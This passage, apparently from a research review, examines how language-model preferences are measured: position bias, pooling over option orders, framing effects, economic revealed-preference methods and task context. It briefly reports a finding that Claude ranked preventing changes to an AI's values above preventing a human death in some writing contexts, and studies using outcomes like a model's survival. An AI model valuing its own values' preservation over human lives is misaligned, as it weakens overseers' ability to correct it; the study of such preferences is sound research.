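| Indifference | The model keeps the same letter, or picks at random | A small improvement settles the choice in both orders |
| A weak preference, outweighed by position or label bias | It keeps the same letter | Only a large improvement settles the choice in both orders |
| Failure to engage with the options | It keeps the same letter | Nothing changes |
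| Opposed preferences under two framings | It keeps the same option within each framing | The effect may differ between framings |

Opposed preferences can arise only if the panel includes different framings as well as both orders. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's support for the safe programme in the outbreak questions was 84% under one wording and 5% under the other. The average, 44.5%, looks close to indifference, although the model had a strong preference under each wording.

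*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) provides some evidence for the weak-preference explanation. They had twelve models choose between assets described by expected return and risk. For open-weight models, they read the score of each option's label directly instead of counting replies. The models ranked the assets consistently, but moving an asset to another place in the menu could change its score. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that this instability affects choices only near indifference. This suggests that position bias is also present when a model strongly prefers one option, but is then too weak to change the choice. If so, position bias isn't a special signal for ties.

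One of their tests, reflexivity, requires two labels for the same alternative to get equal probabilities, and it was among the tests on which models did worst. The same test could also help interpret the choice between the car and $3,000. A choice between a car and an identical car is a tie, so the odds of "A" in that prompt show how the model answers when neither option is better. If the odds are very different for the car against $3,000, the model is probably not treating that choice as a tie.

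### What can held-out choices show?

The improvement in prediction would occur even if the model were never indifferent. Suppose a model values four outcomes, W, X, Y and Z, at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and labelling an outcome A adds 1.5 to its value. The model always picks the option with the higher total.

| Pair | Difference in value | Choices in the two orders | Pooled share for the better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
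| W and X, X and Y, Y and Z | 1 | Whichever is A | 50% |
| W and Y, X and Z | 2 | The better outcome both times | 100% |
| W and Z | 3 | The better outcome both times | 100% |

Pooling makes three of the six pairs look like ties, although the model prefers one outcome in each. The pooled data still give the full ranking, since W averages 83% against the other three outcomes, X 67%, Y 33% and Z 17%. If the researcher instead asked about each pair once in a random order, either outcome would be equally likely to win in each of the three close pairs. The data might then show X beating W, W beating Y, and Y beating X, which no set of utilities can fit. So pooling would improve the predictions here by cancelling the bias, even though the model isn't indifferent.

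The result rules out a model whose answers never depend on the options' content. Such a model would score 50% on every pair after pooling, leaving nothing to predict. The model's answers could still be unrelated to the content on some pairs, as long as they depend on it on enough of the others. If all the test questions use the same wording, the result also can't show whether the model has opposed preferences under different framings. Part of the gain may also come from easier test data, if the researchers pooled the held-out choices too.

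A better test would leave out the pairs on which the model always gives the same letter, fit the utilities to the remaining pairs, and use them to compare the outcomes in the pairs left out. If always giving the same letter expresses indifference, the two outcomes in each left-out pair should have nearly equal utilities. If the model has weak preferences, the differences should be small but real. If it isn't engaging with these pairs, the differences may be any size.

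### How much is the letter A worth?

When *Utility Engineering* appeared, some readers objected online that the order of the options often affected the answers more than preference did. One critic concluded that the preferences were weak at best, and at worst completely dominated by irrelevant habits. A defender replied that order was just one of many influences covered by the variance in Thurstone's model. The paper's first author pointed critics to the argument about indifference.

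The appeal to variance isn't convincing. In Thurstone's model, each outcome has its own random variation, whereas a pull towards A favours the same letter every time. Pooling the two orders makes the pull look like random variation, so it appears in the fitted model as a smaller difference between the outcomes' averages or a larger variance.

Another critic, who had rerun the experiments with the released code, suggested treating position as part of the outcome. "The car, shown as option A" and "the car, shown as option B" would have separate utilities, and the difference would measure the position's value in money or anything else on the scale. The critic noted that this is complicated by the favoured position changing from one question to another in some cases. After hearing the argument about indifference, the critic thought it was sensible and was no longer sure about the proposal.

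The proposal is still useful, because it leads to a test of the argument. Suppose that a sum of m dollars is worth a · ln(m) to the model, the car is worth c, and the letter A adds b. (Mazeika and colleagues found that logarithmic curves fit many of their utilities well.) The model then takes the money when

a · ln(m) + b > c, if the money is option A, and

a · ln(m) > c + b, if the money is option B.

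As the sum rises, the model switches from the car to the money at a lower amount when the money is option A than when it is option B. Suppose these amounts are $2,000 and $8,000. The car is then worth their geometric mean, √(2,000 × 8,000) = $4,000, and the letter A is worth as much as doubling the money. At $3,000, this model would answer "A" in both orders, as GPT-4o did, even though it prefers the car.

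The model would also answer "A" in both orders for every sum between $2,000 and $8,000. If that meant indifference, the model would be indifferent between the car and $2,000 and also between the car and $8,000, although it presumably prefers $8,000 to $2,000. If answering "A" in both orders is a sign of indifference, the two switching points should be close together.

GPT-4o's three published comparisons give only an upper limit on b. The model chose the car over $1,000 when the money was A, and chose $10,000 over the car when the money was B. By the inequalities above, 2b is less than a · ln(10), so the letter affected the choice less than multiplying the sum by √10, or about 3.2, would. Its effect could have been almost zero, which would support the indifference explanation, or nearly as large as that of tripling the sum, which would not. Asking about more sums between $1,000 and $10,000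 in both orders would narrow the range.

### When a fixed letter looks like neutrality

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, argue that a fixed letter often means the model isn't responding to the options at all. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, covering trade-offs at work and conflicts between broader values, none of which had a correct answer. Nine models answered each one 40 times, 20 times in each order, with a single letter. Won and colleagues then calculated an index of how strongly each model committed to one side. If P is the pooled share for one option, the index is the average of

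2 · |P − 0.5|

over the 18 dilemmas. It is 1 for a model that always picks the same option and 0 for a model at 50% on every dilemma. They call a dilemma *position-locked* if the most common letter is the same in both orders.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 on the index and had no locked dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18, and its score of 0.06 makes it look almost perfectly neutral. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 replies in each order, so its pooled share was exactly 50%. Across the nine models, the correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. Won and colleagues say this correlation is mostly arithmetic, because a locked dilemma usually has a pooled share near 50% and so adds little to the index.

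Some dilemmas will also look locked by chance. With 20 replies per order, an indifferent model that answers at random will have the same majority letter in both orders 33.9% of the time, or on about 6 of 18 dilemmas. Opus was locked on 11, which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.017). Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, which could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). Counting majorities discards much of the evidence, because a split of 11 to 9 counts the same as 20 to 0. On one dilemma, Opus gave the same letter in all 40 replies, which is clearly not random.

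The more informative experiment repeated the questions under other conditions. Each cell gives the index, then the share of locked dilemmas.

| Model | Usual client software | Direct access to the model | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34, 61% | 0.66, 39% | 0.64, 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48, 50% | 0.79, 28% | 0.67, 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06, 100% | Not available | 0.63, 22% |

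All three models committed much more strongly once the conditions changed. A settled indifference between the options should have persisted when the software changed, so the original scores are little evidence of these models' values. Won and colleagues think the scores with reasoning reflect the content of the options, but they don't regard those as the true scores either.

Reasoning only partly explains the rise in the Claude models' index. The biggest increase came from replacing the client software, with reasoning off before and after the change. Even with reasoning enabled, Opus used it on only 17.6% of prompts. Adding a typical AI-agent system prompt was enough to shift its answers noticeably.

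A letter can also stand in for a refusal. With direct access, Opus declined to choose in 10.3% of replies, sometimes on the grounds that a single letter would distort the decision. Through the usual client, it never declined. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 26 of the 39 replies collected for one dilemma were refusals or hedges, but the original software extracted an A or a B from each, so the dilemma looked locked until those replies were discarded.

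This is strong evidence that DeepSeek failed to engage in the original setup, since it seems very unlikely to have been indifferent on all 18 dilemmas. For Opus, the experiment can't distinguish weak preferences from a failure to engage, because Won and colleagues never made one side of a dilemma more attractive. Their results also don't refute the claim about GPT-4o and the car, where changing the sum did change the answer.

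Won and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Ask every question in both orders.
2. Record whether the majority letter is the same in both.
3. Report the share of locked questions next to the index.
4. Don't interpret a low index until the share of locked questions has been compared with what chance would produce.
5. If many questions are locked, also report the index for the rest.

On the 7 dilemmas where Opus wasn't locked, its index was 0.62, compared with 0.34 overall. Some increase is inevitable, because removing locked questions removes many of those near 50%. When comparing models, Won and colleagues count a disagreement only if the two pooled shares are on opposite sides of 50%, each at least 10 points away. GPT-5.5 and Grok-3 disagree on 10 of the 18 dilemmas by this standard, which position lock can hardly explain.

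### Letting the model say "equal"

A model that would otherwise have to express indifference by picking a letter can be offered a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed "equal preference" and "depends" as answers. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Gemma-3-4B chose "equal" about 70% of the time, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "depends".

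Forcing models to choose evidently hides a lot of neutrality, at least for abstract values. Removing the neutral answers also made the remaining ones more informative. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of the values with a ranking based on its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because too few firm choices were left to rank the values reliably.

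However, answering "depends" doesn't imply indifference, since someone who says that the choice between truthfulness and privacy depends on the situation may have firm views about every situation. "Depends" is also a more natural reply to a question about abstract values than to a choice between a car and $3,000, so these rates don't measure how often models are indifferent between concrete outcomes.

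The order of the options can also affect whether a model gives a neutral answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social bias that allowed it to abstain, with the options in three orders. The overall abstention rate hardly changed with the order, but on 7.8% of the questions, reordering alone made the model switch between abstaining and answering.

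Models may also fail to choose a neutral answer when they should, even if one is offered. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt listed a set of preferences, which were not the models' own, and asked which of two bundles those preferences favoured. Two models were right whenever the preferences settled the matter, but almost never chose "can't decide" when the preferences left it open.

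A direct test of the indifference claim would present each pair to the model as a forced choice in both orders, and also with "equal" allowed. If "always A" reflects indifference, the pairs that get "always A" should be the ones that get "equal" when it is allowed.

### What to report beside a pooled figure

A pooled share is easier to interpret when researchers also publish three other results:

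- *The share in each order.* Shares of 50% and 50% have the same average as 100% and 0%, but only the latter reveal a fixed letter. If the panel includes several framings, each needs its own pair of figures.
- *The flip rate*, which is how often the chosen option changes when the options swap places, next to how often repeated replies to the same prompt differ.
- *The response to changed stakes.* Making one option better or worse shows whether the model is responding to the content, and by how much the option has to change before the model picks it in both orders.

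Leaving out the flip rate can create a false finding. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines whether models prefer text written by the same model. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions it had written, it preferred the model-written text 63% of the time overall, well below its preference for text by other models. But its answer flipped with the order in 72% of these comparisons, compared with 26% of the others. Among comparisons with the same winner in both orders, it preferred its own text 83% of the time, nearly the same as its preference for text by other models.

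A change in stakes is a useful test only if it ought to affect the choice. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered a small Qwen model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. The model chose the later payment 47–53% of the time, which they traced to position rather than uncertainty. Raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. That alone doesn't prove the model was ignoring the options, because money that arrives after the deadline is useless whatever the amount. Its frequent choice of a payment that would come too late is better evidence. Moving the deadline beyond ten years would be a more informative test, since the later payment would then arrive in time.

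## What would a preference that does not depend on framing be?

In the outbreak questions, GPT-4.1 chose the safe programme 100% of the time when the prompt described outcomes as lives saved and 38% when it described them as deaths. Asking which figure shows the model's real preference assumes that it has one independent of how the programmes are described. Economists face the same problem with people and have proposed several ways to derive a single preference from choices that change with the description.

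### Options and frames

In standard economic theory, a choice depends only on the options. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) make choice depend on both a set of options, A, and a frame, f. A frame is information that the chooser can observe and that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of a list or which option is marked as the default. For a language model, the frame is the version of the question.

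An observer who ignores the frame sees somebody choose different options from the same set, and may conclude that the person is indifferent between them. Salant and Rubinstein show why this can be wrong. Suppose a shopper reads down a list and takes the first item that is good enough. Across all possible orders, the shopper will sometimes pick each good-enough item, and so will seem indifferent between them. But the shopper may like some of them much more than others, and would be better off if those came earlier in the list.

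Sometimes no ranking fits the choices. A person might rank x above y and y above z, but take the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. Offered all three, this person takes x or z and never y. But when offered only x and y, or only y and z, the person sometimes takes y, so neither x nor z is always chosen over y.

### Keeping only the rankings that no frame reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame or the other options. GPT-4.1 most often chose the safe programme under the gain wording and the risky one under the loss wording. If we treat its most common answer as its choice, neither programme ranks above the other. If the safe programme saved 500 people instead of 200, the model would presumably choose it under both wordings, and the safe programme would then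 rank above the risky one.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings contain no cycles if the agent chooses something from every finite set of options. They also prove that any other relation that never overrules the agent's choices ranks fewer pairs of options.

One objection is that the method gives no ranking in exactly the cases where framing matters. Adding versions to the panel can only remove rankings, so enough odd wordings might leave almost none. Bernheim (2016) defends partial answers in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. If the price a person will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on the frame, then the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person. Bernheim doubts that a more exact figure always exists, because people may weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to choose.

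This could easily be true of a language model too. But a system that has to pick a programme needs another rule to cover the gaps.

### Learning from consistent choosers

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, try to say more by studying a population. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do so when they have to opt out. The method makes four assumptions:

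- The frame doesn't change what anyone prefers.
- Who gets which frame is unrelated to how they would choose.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame moves everybody it affects in the same direction.

On these assumptions, the 40% who opt in would also have shared their data under the other policy, and the 35% who opt out would also have refused. So 75% of customers choose consistently, and the share of them who prefer to share their data is

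0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 53%.

The other 25% choose whichever option the frame favors, and their choices alone don't show which option they prefer. We can therefore conclude only that between 40% and 65% of the whole population prefer to share.

Goldin and Reck designed the method for data in which each person sees only one frame. A researcher can put every frame to a model and see directly where it is consistent, but has to decide what counts as the population. The population could be many questions put to one model, and the method might then estimate how often the model prefers the cautious option. For a single question on which the answer changes with the frame, there is only one chooser, and the method cannot show which option the model prefers.

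People who choose consistently can also be wrong. Goldin and Reck concede that their third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under every frame, which is the problem of shared bias. Consistent choosers may also want different things from other people. To address this, Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people with similar characteristics, or changing how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want, for instance by making some of them memorise a ten-digit number. Switching a model's reasoning on or off might serve the same purpose, but only if reasoning doesn't change the model's preferences, which nobody has established.

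Some critics reject the search for hidden preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. Thoma (2021) describes Sugden as objecting to "latent preference" and "inner rational agency". This objection applies less to the 53% figure than to estimates for the whole population. As Goldin and Reck point out, someone who thinks that inconsistent choosers have no preference worth respecting can stop at the result for the consistent ones.

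### Giving one frame priority

Another approach is to pick one frame, or one set of weights, and treat its result as the preference. This always gives an answer, but the choice of frame or weights needs a reason.

Bernheim and Rangel accept one kind of reason for discounting a choice, that the chooser misunderstood the options. Suppose a person picks x after hearing the options described, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, we should trust the choice of x. Similarly, a developer can discard a version of a prompt if typos hide one of the options. It's much harder to argue that "200 saved" or "400 die" misleads the reader about the options.

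*Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioral Datasets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2009) proposes inferring the underlying preference from observed choices, using a theory of how frames distort them. The correction for position bias in model judges is similar, since it assumes that being listed first gives any option the same advantage. The result is only as good as that assumption, and there is no equally natural assumption about how the words "saved" and "die" distort a choice.

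Bernheim and Rangel object to counting frames and following the majority, because anyone can produce more variants of a frame, and a rare frame may be the one in which people understand their options best. A developer could sensibly weight each wording by how often users write it to predict what an average user would have been told, but how common a wording is isn't evidence about which programme is better.

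### When the weights decide the answer

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, give a case where the weights matter a great deal. They asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine being a living person in a vote between A and B. Everyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die if B gets less than half of the vote.

The personal wording gives the rules from the voter's side, starting with the promise that a person who chooses A will survive. In the group wording, those who chose B will die if more than half choose A, and everyone will survive if more than half choose B. Each model answered each wording 20 times in separate conversations, at a temperature of 0.1.

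| Wording | A | B | Refusal or no clear choice | Share choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 1,472 | 70 | 98 | 4.3% |
| Group | 346 | 1,128 | 166 | 68.8% |

The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models changed much less, from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%. Replies with a visible reasoning trace were less sensitive to the wording. Their share choosing B rose from 0.3% to 25.4%, compared with a rise from 5.4% to 81.1% for replies without one. But the replies with traces may have come from a different mix of models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

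The study has other limitations. It used only one pair of wordings and always labelled the safe choice A. Its significance tests treat every reply as independent, although 20 replies from one model at such a low temperature will often be nearly identical.

The two wordings also may not be equivalent, because they give the same rules but not necessarily the same information. Choosing A guarantees a voter's own survival, so the main reason to choose B is to protect other people who might choose it. How strong that reason is depends on how many others will choose B. If everybody reads the same question, its wording is evidence about how they will vote, and a model could reasonably be more willing to choose B when the text draws attention to everyone surviving together.

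Now suppose a system pools all these replies, giving the group wording a weight of w and the personal wording 1 − w. The share for B is

0.043 · (1 − w) + 0.688 · w,

which passes one half when w is about 0.71.

| Group wordings per personal wording | A | B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4% | 36.5% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 47.3% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 38.3% | 52.7% | 9.1% |

A wins with equal weights, and B wins with three group wordings for each personal one. With two, the result depends on how the system treats refusals, because B has more votes than A but less than half the total. B overtakes A at a weight of about 0.64. A developer could therefore reverse the result unintentionally by adding one or two wordings to the panel.

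Reweighting the versions can't always change which option wins. With refusals set aside, an option's pooled share lies between its lowest and highest shares across the versions, so an option with a majority under every version has a majority under any weights. In the DeepSeek and Gemini families, A got more votes than B under both wordings, so no weighting of the two would favour B. In the other nine families, the favourite changed with the wording. Bernheim and Rangel's method, applied to each family's most common choice, would therefore rank A above B for two families and give no ranking for nine.

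Excluding refusals, B's share was 4.5% under the personal wording and 76.5% under the group wording. If we treat each reply as a separate chooser and accept the four assumptions, Goldin and Reck's formula implies that only 28% of choosers are consistent, and that 16% of those prefer B. The equally weighted average is 40.5%, much closer to one half, because everyone who follows the frame counts as half a vote for each side, which dilutes the votes of those who don't. Goldin and Reck point out this effect in a footnote on referendums whose result depends on the wording.

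### Is the midpoint between gain and loss neutral?

Equal weights seem neutral. For option order, they make sense because each option appears in each position once.

Gain and loss wordings don't have this symmetry. The safe programme is still the safe programme when the prompt counts deaths. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing it would be d without any framing effect, that the gain wording adds g, and that the loss wording subtracts l. The average over the two is

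d + (g − l) / 2,

which equals d only if the wordings push equally hard. If g is 2 and l is 0.5, a model with no preference (d = 0) will average 0.75, which corresponds to choosing the safe programme 68% of the time. Choices under the two wordings reveal d + g and d − l, and many combinations of d, g and l fit the same pair of figures.

As with position bias, the midpoint depends on the scale. For shares of 95% and 60%, averaging the probabilities gives 77.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 84%.

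A prompt that states both the number saved and the number who die is another version with its own order and emphasis, so it does not provide the missing neutral point. A model's answer to it could fall between its answers to the other two versions or outside that range. The combined prompt does give the reader all the figures, which is a reason to prefer it.

### Paying to trade back and forth

We can argue for removing framing effects without knowing the true preference, because an agent whose preferences reverse with the frame can lose money and get nothing in return. Philosophers call this a money pump.

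Suppose an agent has $50 at stake in a gamble, with a 60% chance of keeping all of it and a 40% chance of losing it all. A trader offers to swap the gamble for a certain $30. The agent values the sure option at $2 more than the gamble when the trader describes it as keeping $30 of the $50, but at $3 less than the gamble when the trader describes it as losing $20.

| Trader's description of the sure option | What the agent does | Agent then holds | Total paid |
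|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nothing | Gamble | $0 |
| "Keep $30" | Pays $1 to swap | Sure $30 | $1 |
| "Lose $20" | Pays $1 to swap back | Gamble | $2 |

The agent is back where it started, but $2 poorer. The trader could take almost $5 a round by charging more. A person would probably notice after a round or two and stop, but a model that handles each offer in a new conversation might keep trading, because it has no memory of the earlier trades.

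A fixed panel blocks this. Whatever the trader writes, the system values each option x under every version v in the panel and takes the weighted average:

V(x) = Σᵥ wᵥ · uᵥ(x).

With equal weights, the sure option is worth (2 − 3)/2 = −$0.50 compared with the gamble, so the agent keeps the gamble under either description. If it had started with the sure option, it would have paid up to 50 cents once for the gamble, then refused to pay to swap back. It also can't pay at every step of a longer series of trades and end where it began, because it pays only when V rises by more than the price, and the changes in V around any such loop add up to zero.

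This protection does not show whether the weights are right. With a weight of 0.7 on the "keep" wording, the sure option would be worth 50 cents more than the gamble, and the trader still couldn't make money from the agent.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their method also prevents a money pump. An agent that swaps only for a higher-ranked option would refuse both of the trader's offers. The drawback is that it would keep whichever option it started with.

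Even with a fixed panel, a trader can exploit the system by changing something that every version shares. Suppose the conversation before the offer includes a story about a gambler's regret, and the system puts that conversation in every prompt. The story might add $1 to the value of the sure option in every version, which would move the difference from −$0.50 to +$0.50. The trader can reverse this by leaving the story out, so the money pump works again, though it now makes at most $1 a round instead of $5. The same thing can happen if the system builds its panel by paraphrasing the trader's offer, because the paraphrases keep the offer's frame.

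The system can also have cyclic preferences without any change of frame, if it compares two options at a time and follows the majority of versions. Suppose one version ranks three options X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two versions to one. The system would pay to swap Z for Y, Y for X, and X for Z, although each version is consistent. Averaging the values avoids this because it gives each option a single number.

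Circles can also make Bernheim and Rangel's method fail if the researcher asks only about pairs. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. The three-way choice breaks the circle because the method does not rank c above a if the agent ever picks a when c is available.

### When do two descriptions pose the same problem?

All of these methods require deciding what counts as part of the options and what counts as part of the frame, and that decision can determine whether a model counts as inconsistent. Goldin and Reck give the example of a person who chooses ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter. The season isn't a frame, because it changes which of the two the person wants. Salant and Rubinstein likewise exclude the case of a matchmaker who picks different men for different women, since each couple is a different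 outcome.

Anyone can explain away an inconsistency by defining the options in more detail. If "the safe programme, described in terms of lives saved" and "the safe programme, described in terms of deaths" counted as two different options, GPT-4.1 would never have reversed a choice. But Bernheim and Rangel observe that if every feature of the situation becomes part of the options, each option appears in only one decision. A choice would then provide no guidance about any other decision.

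They suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. If a planner has to give a person a red car or a green one, the colour matters just as much as it would if the person chose, so it belongs to the option. The time at which the person chooses wouldn't matter to the planner, so it belongs to the frame. In the outbreak question, the number of people each programme saves would matter just as much to a health official who took over the decision. The word "die" in the model's prompt would not matter to the official, who never read it. An editorial's readership would still matter to someone who took over writing it, so a model may have good reason to write different things for different readers.

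The test is less clear when the description itself affects somebody. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* argues that frames matter for welfare even if the chooser has no control over them. A patient who hears that 10 in 100 people die during an operation may be more frightened than one who hears that 90 in 100 survive, and that fear is part of the outcome. This is a good reason for a model to word its advice carefully. The argument is much weaker when a model chooses a programme for people who will never see the prompt, since the wording can affect them only by changing the choice.

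Many changes of context alter both the problem and the frame. Asking for a newspaper editorial instead of a school essay changes the audience, but it may also make the tone more dramatic, which shouldn't affect which programme is better. Averaging the editorials with the essays would hide both effects. It makes more sense to vary the tone within each task, pool each task's answers, and then ask whether the difference in audience justifies any remaining disagreement.

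## Do pooled preferences hold when the model's task changes?

Researchers usually measure a model's preferences with a bare question that asks it only to choose. In ordinary use, a model makes such choices while doing another task, such as writing an article or advising a customer. If that task changes the answer, a preference pooled over many versions of the bare question will be a poor guide to what the model does in ordinary use.

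### Stability under small changes

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities they had fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on superficial features of the prompt. They asked the same questions in seven languages, including Arabic, Korean and Russian. They changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They reworded "Which option do you prefer?" as "Which of these choices would you select?", and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. Finally, they placed the questions after part of a software project, a bug report and the model's attempted fix. One question was whether to save a child from a terminal illness or OpenAI's model weights from deletion.

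For each kind of change, they refitted the utilities and report high correlations with those from the other prompts. They also followed seven outcomes through ten stages of a software log, and describe the drift in GPT-4o-mini's utilities as minimal, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If these slopes are per stage, the largest amounts to a change of about 0.6 over the whole log, on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3.

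This is good evidence that small changes rarely disturb the overall ranking in these two models. But Mazeika and colleagues show that the correlations are high by comparing them with a baseline of randomly generated utilities, which correlate with real ones at around zero. That baseline is easy to exceed. The outcomes range from an asteroid impact to the gift of a kayak, so any two rankings that put the asteroid near the bottom will agree far better than random ones.

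A high correlation can also hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose 50 outcomes fall into five groups of ten, and a model always ranks the groups in the same order. Now shuffle the outcomes within each group at random. The ranks from 1 to 50 have a variance of 208.25, of which only 8.25 lies within the groups, so the expected correlation between the old and new rankings is

(208.25 − 8.25) / 208.25 ≈ 0.96.

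The new ranking contains no trace of the model's preferences within any group, yet the correlation looks excellent.

The software check has a different weakness. The bug report was unrelated to the choice, so the model could ignore it when answering.

### The same choices inside five tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* placed each choice between two options within a writing task. A line at the top of the prompt assigned the task of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. A second line, after the options, told the model to reason within that task. The model could then write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. A fifth context presented the question without either line. The researchers put every question to five models, with the options in both orders, and collected over 1.2 million choices.

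In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has better vibes, and two were more factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. The researchers tested whether a model's choices on each question differed between each pair of contexts. They also tested changes of wording and temperature on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What changed | Tests with a significant difference | Share |
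|---|---|---|
| Task context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

The temperature result is what chance would produce, since a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. The paraphrase result is imprecise, because 3 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 27%. Task context clearly mattered more than temperature and very probably more than wording. Its share was also 37% across all five models together, but individual models ranged from 15 of 60 tests for Llama 3.1 8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

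Even Claude's choices about life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts. Since that question has a right answer, some of those choices must have been wrong. But the shifts on factual questions were small. The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries (the Global North and South) moved by 0.4 places between contexts on factual questions, compared with 1.9 on subjective ones.

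The order of the options also mattered more in some tasks than in others. Claude chose the same country in both orders in 92% of comparisons with the bare question, but in only 72% when it was writing a Reddit post. A developer who finds little position bias with the bare question therefore can't assume there will be little in other tasks.

The second experiment repeated the design of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own survival. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each context. The full rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, the same as in the shuffled example, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

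The actual rankings were much less scrambled than in that example. Within each group of outcomes, the average correlation between contexts ranged from 0.88 for human lives to 0.96 for world events. The 60.8% figure also counts an outcome if it qualifies in any of the ten pairs of contexts. For a single pair, the share was 21.9%, and the average outcome moved 2.5 places out of 50. The paper's statement that fine-grained rankings "collapse" is therefore too strong.

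Small shifts in preferences can still reverse an important comparison. For six of seven world regions, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who asked only the bare question would not have found this ranking.

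### How far do exchange rates move?

Fitted utilities also imply exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as equal to one life. For every pair of outcomes, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* divided one utility by the other in each of five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median across pairs averaged 2.47 over the models, ranging from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude.

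This figure probably exaggerates the effect of context. The largest and smallest of five noisy estimates will differ even if context has no effect. A ratio also varies widely when its denominator is close to zero, as the utility of receiving $1 presumably is. Dividing by the utility of $1 million or $100 million avoids the second problem. With those denominators, the relative value of a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

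The researchers conclude that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double from one context to another. That follows if each extra dollar is worth the same to the model, but if utility rises with the logarithm of the sum, the change is far larger. A life worth $1 million in one context would be worth 10^(6 × 1.89) dollars, or over $200 billion, in a context where its utility relative to $1 million was 1.89 times as high. Such dollar figures therefore mean little without the context and the assumed utility curve.

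### The bare question is a context too

The rankings of the 50 outcomes don't support the idea that the bare question gives an answer in the middle, even though it mentions no audience that could sway the answer. The table shows how far an outcome moves, on average, between each context and the other four, calculated from the distances in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*.

| Context | Average move to the other four contexts, in places |
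|---|---|
| Reddit post | 3.0 |
| Bare question | 2.7 |
| School essay | 2.3 |
| Video script | 2.3 |
| News article | 2.3 |

The paper describes the bare question as often being an outlier. In this experiment it was the second most unusual of the five contexts, though by less than half a place. The reasoning models wrote in reply was also distinctive, with a formal, essay-like style and the most hedging of any context.

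In the country experiment, all five models favoured the Global North more with the bare question than they did on average across the contexts. An earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues had put 20.3 million bare questions about places to GPT-4o-mini and concluded that it systematically favours the Global North. The model's answers agreed 97% of the time when the order was swapped, but this stability doesn't show how strongly it would favour the Global North in a video script.

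Shopping choices show a similar pattern. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure as when it suggested a practical purpose. Most of the gap came from the practical cues, because the models already leaned towards premium products without a cue. Some of the cues also change the decision itself, since a special treat is a good reason to spend more. Paying with a gift card instead of a current account is a much weaker reason, and it had the smallest effect, raising premium choices by 36%, compared with 248% for a special treat.

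Pooling over orders and paraphrases of the bare question therefore doesn't estimate an average over the model's uses. Let p(a | c) be the share of choices for option a in context c, averaged over orders and paraphrases, and let w_c be the share of real uses that have that context. If c = 0 is the bare question, the error in using it to estimate the average over uses is

p(a | 0) − Σ w_c · p(a | c).

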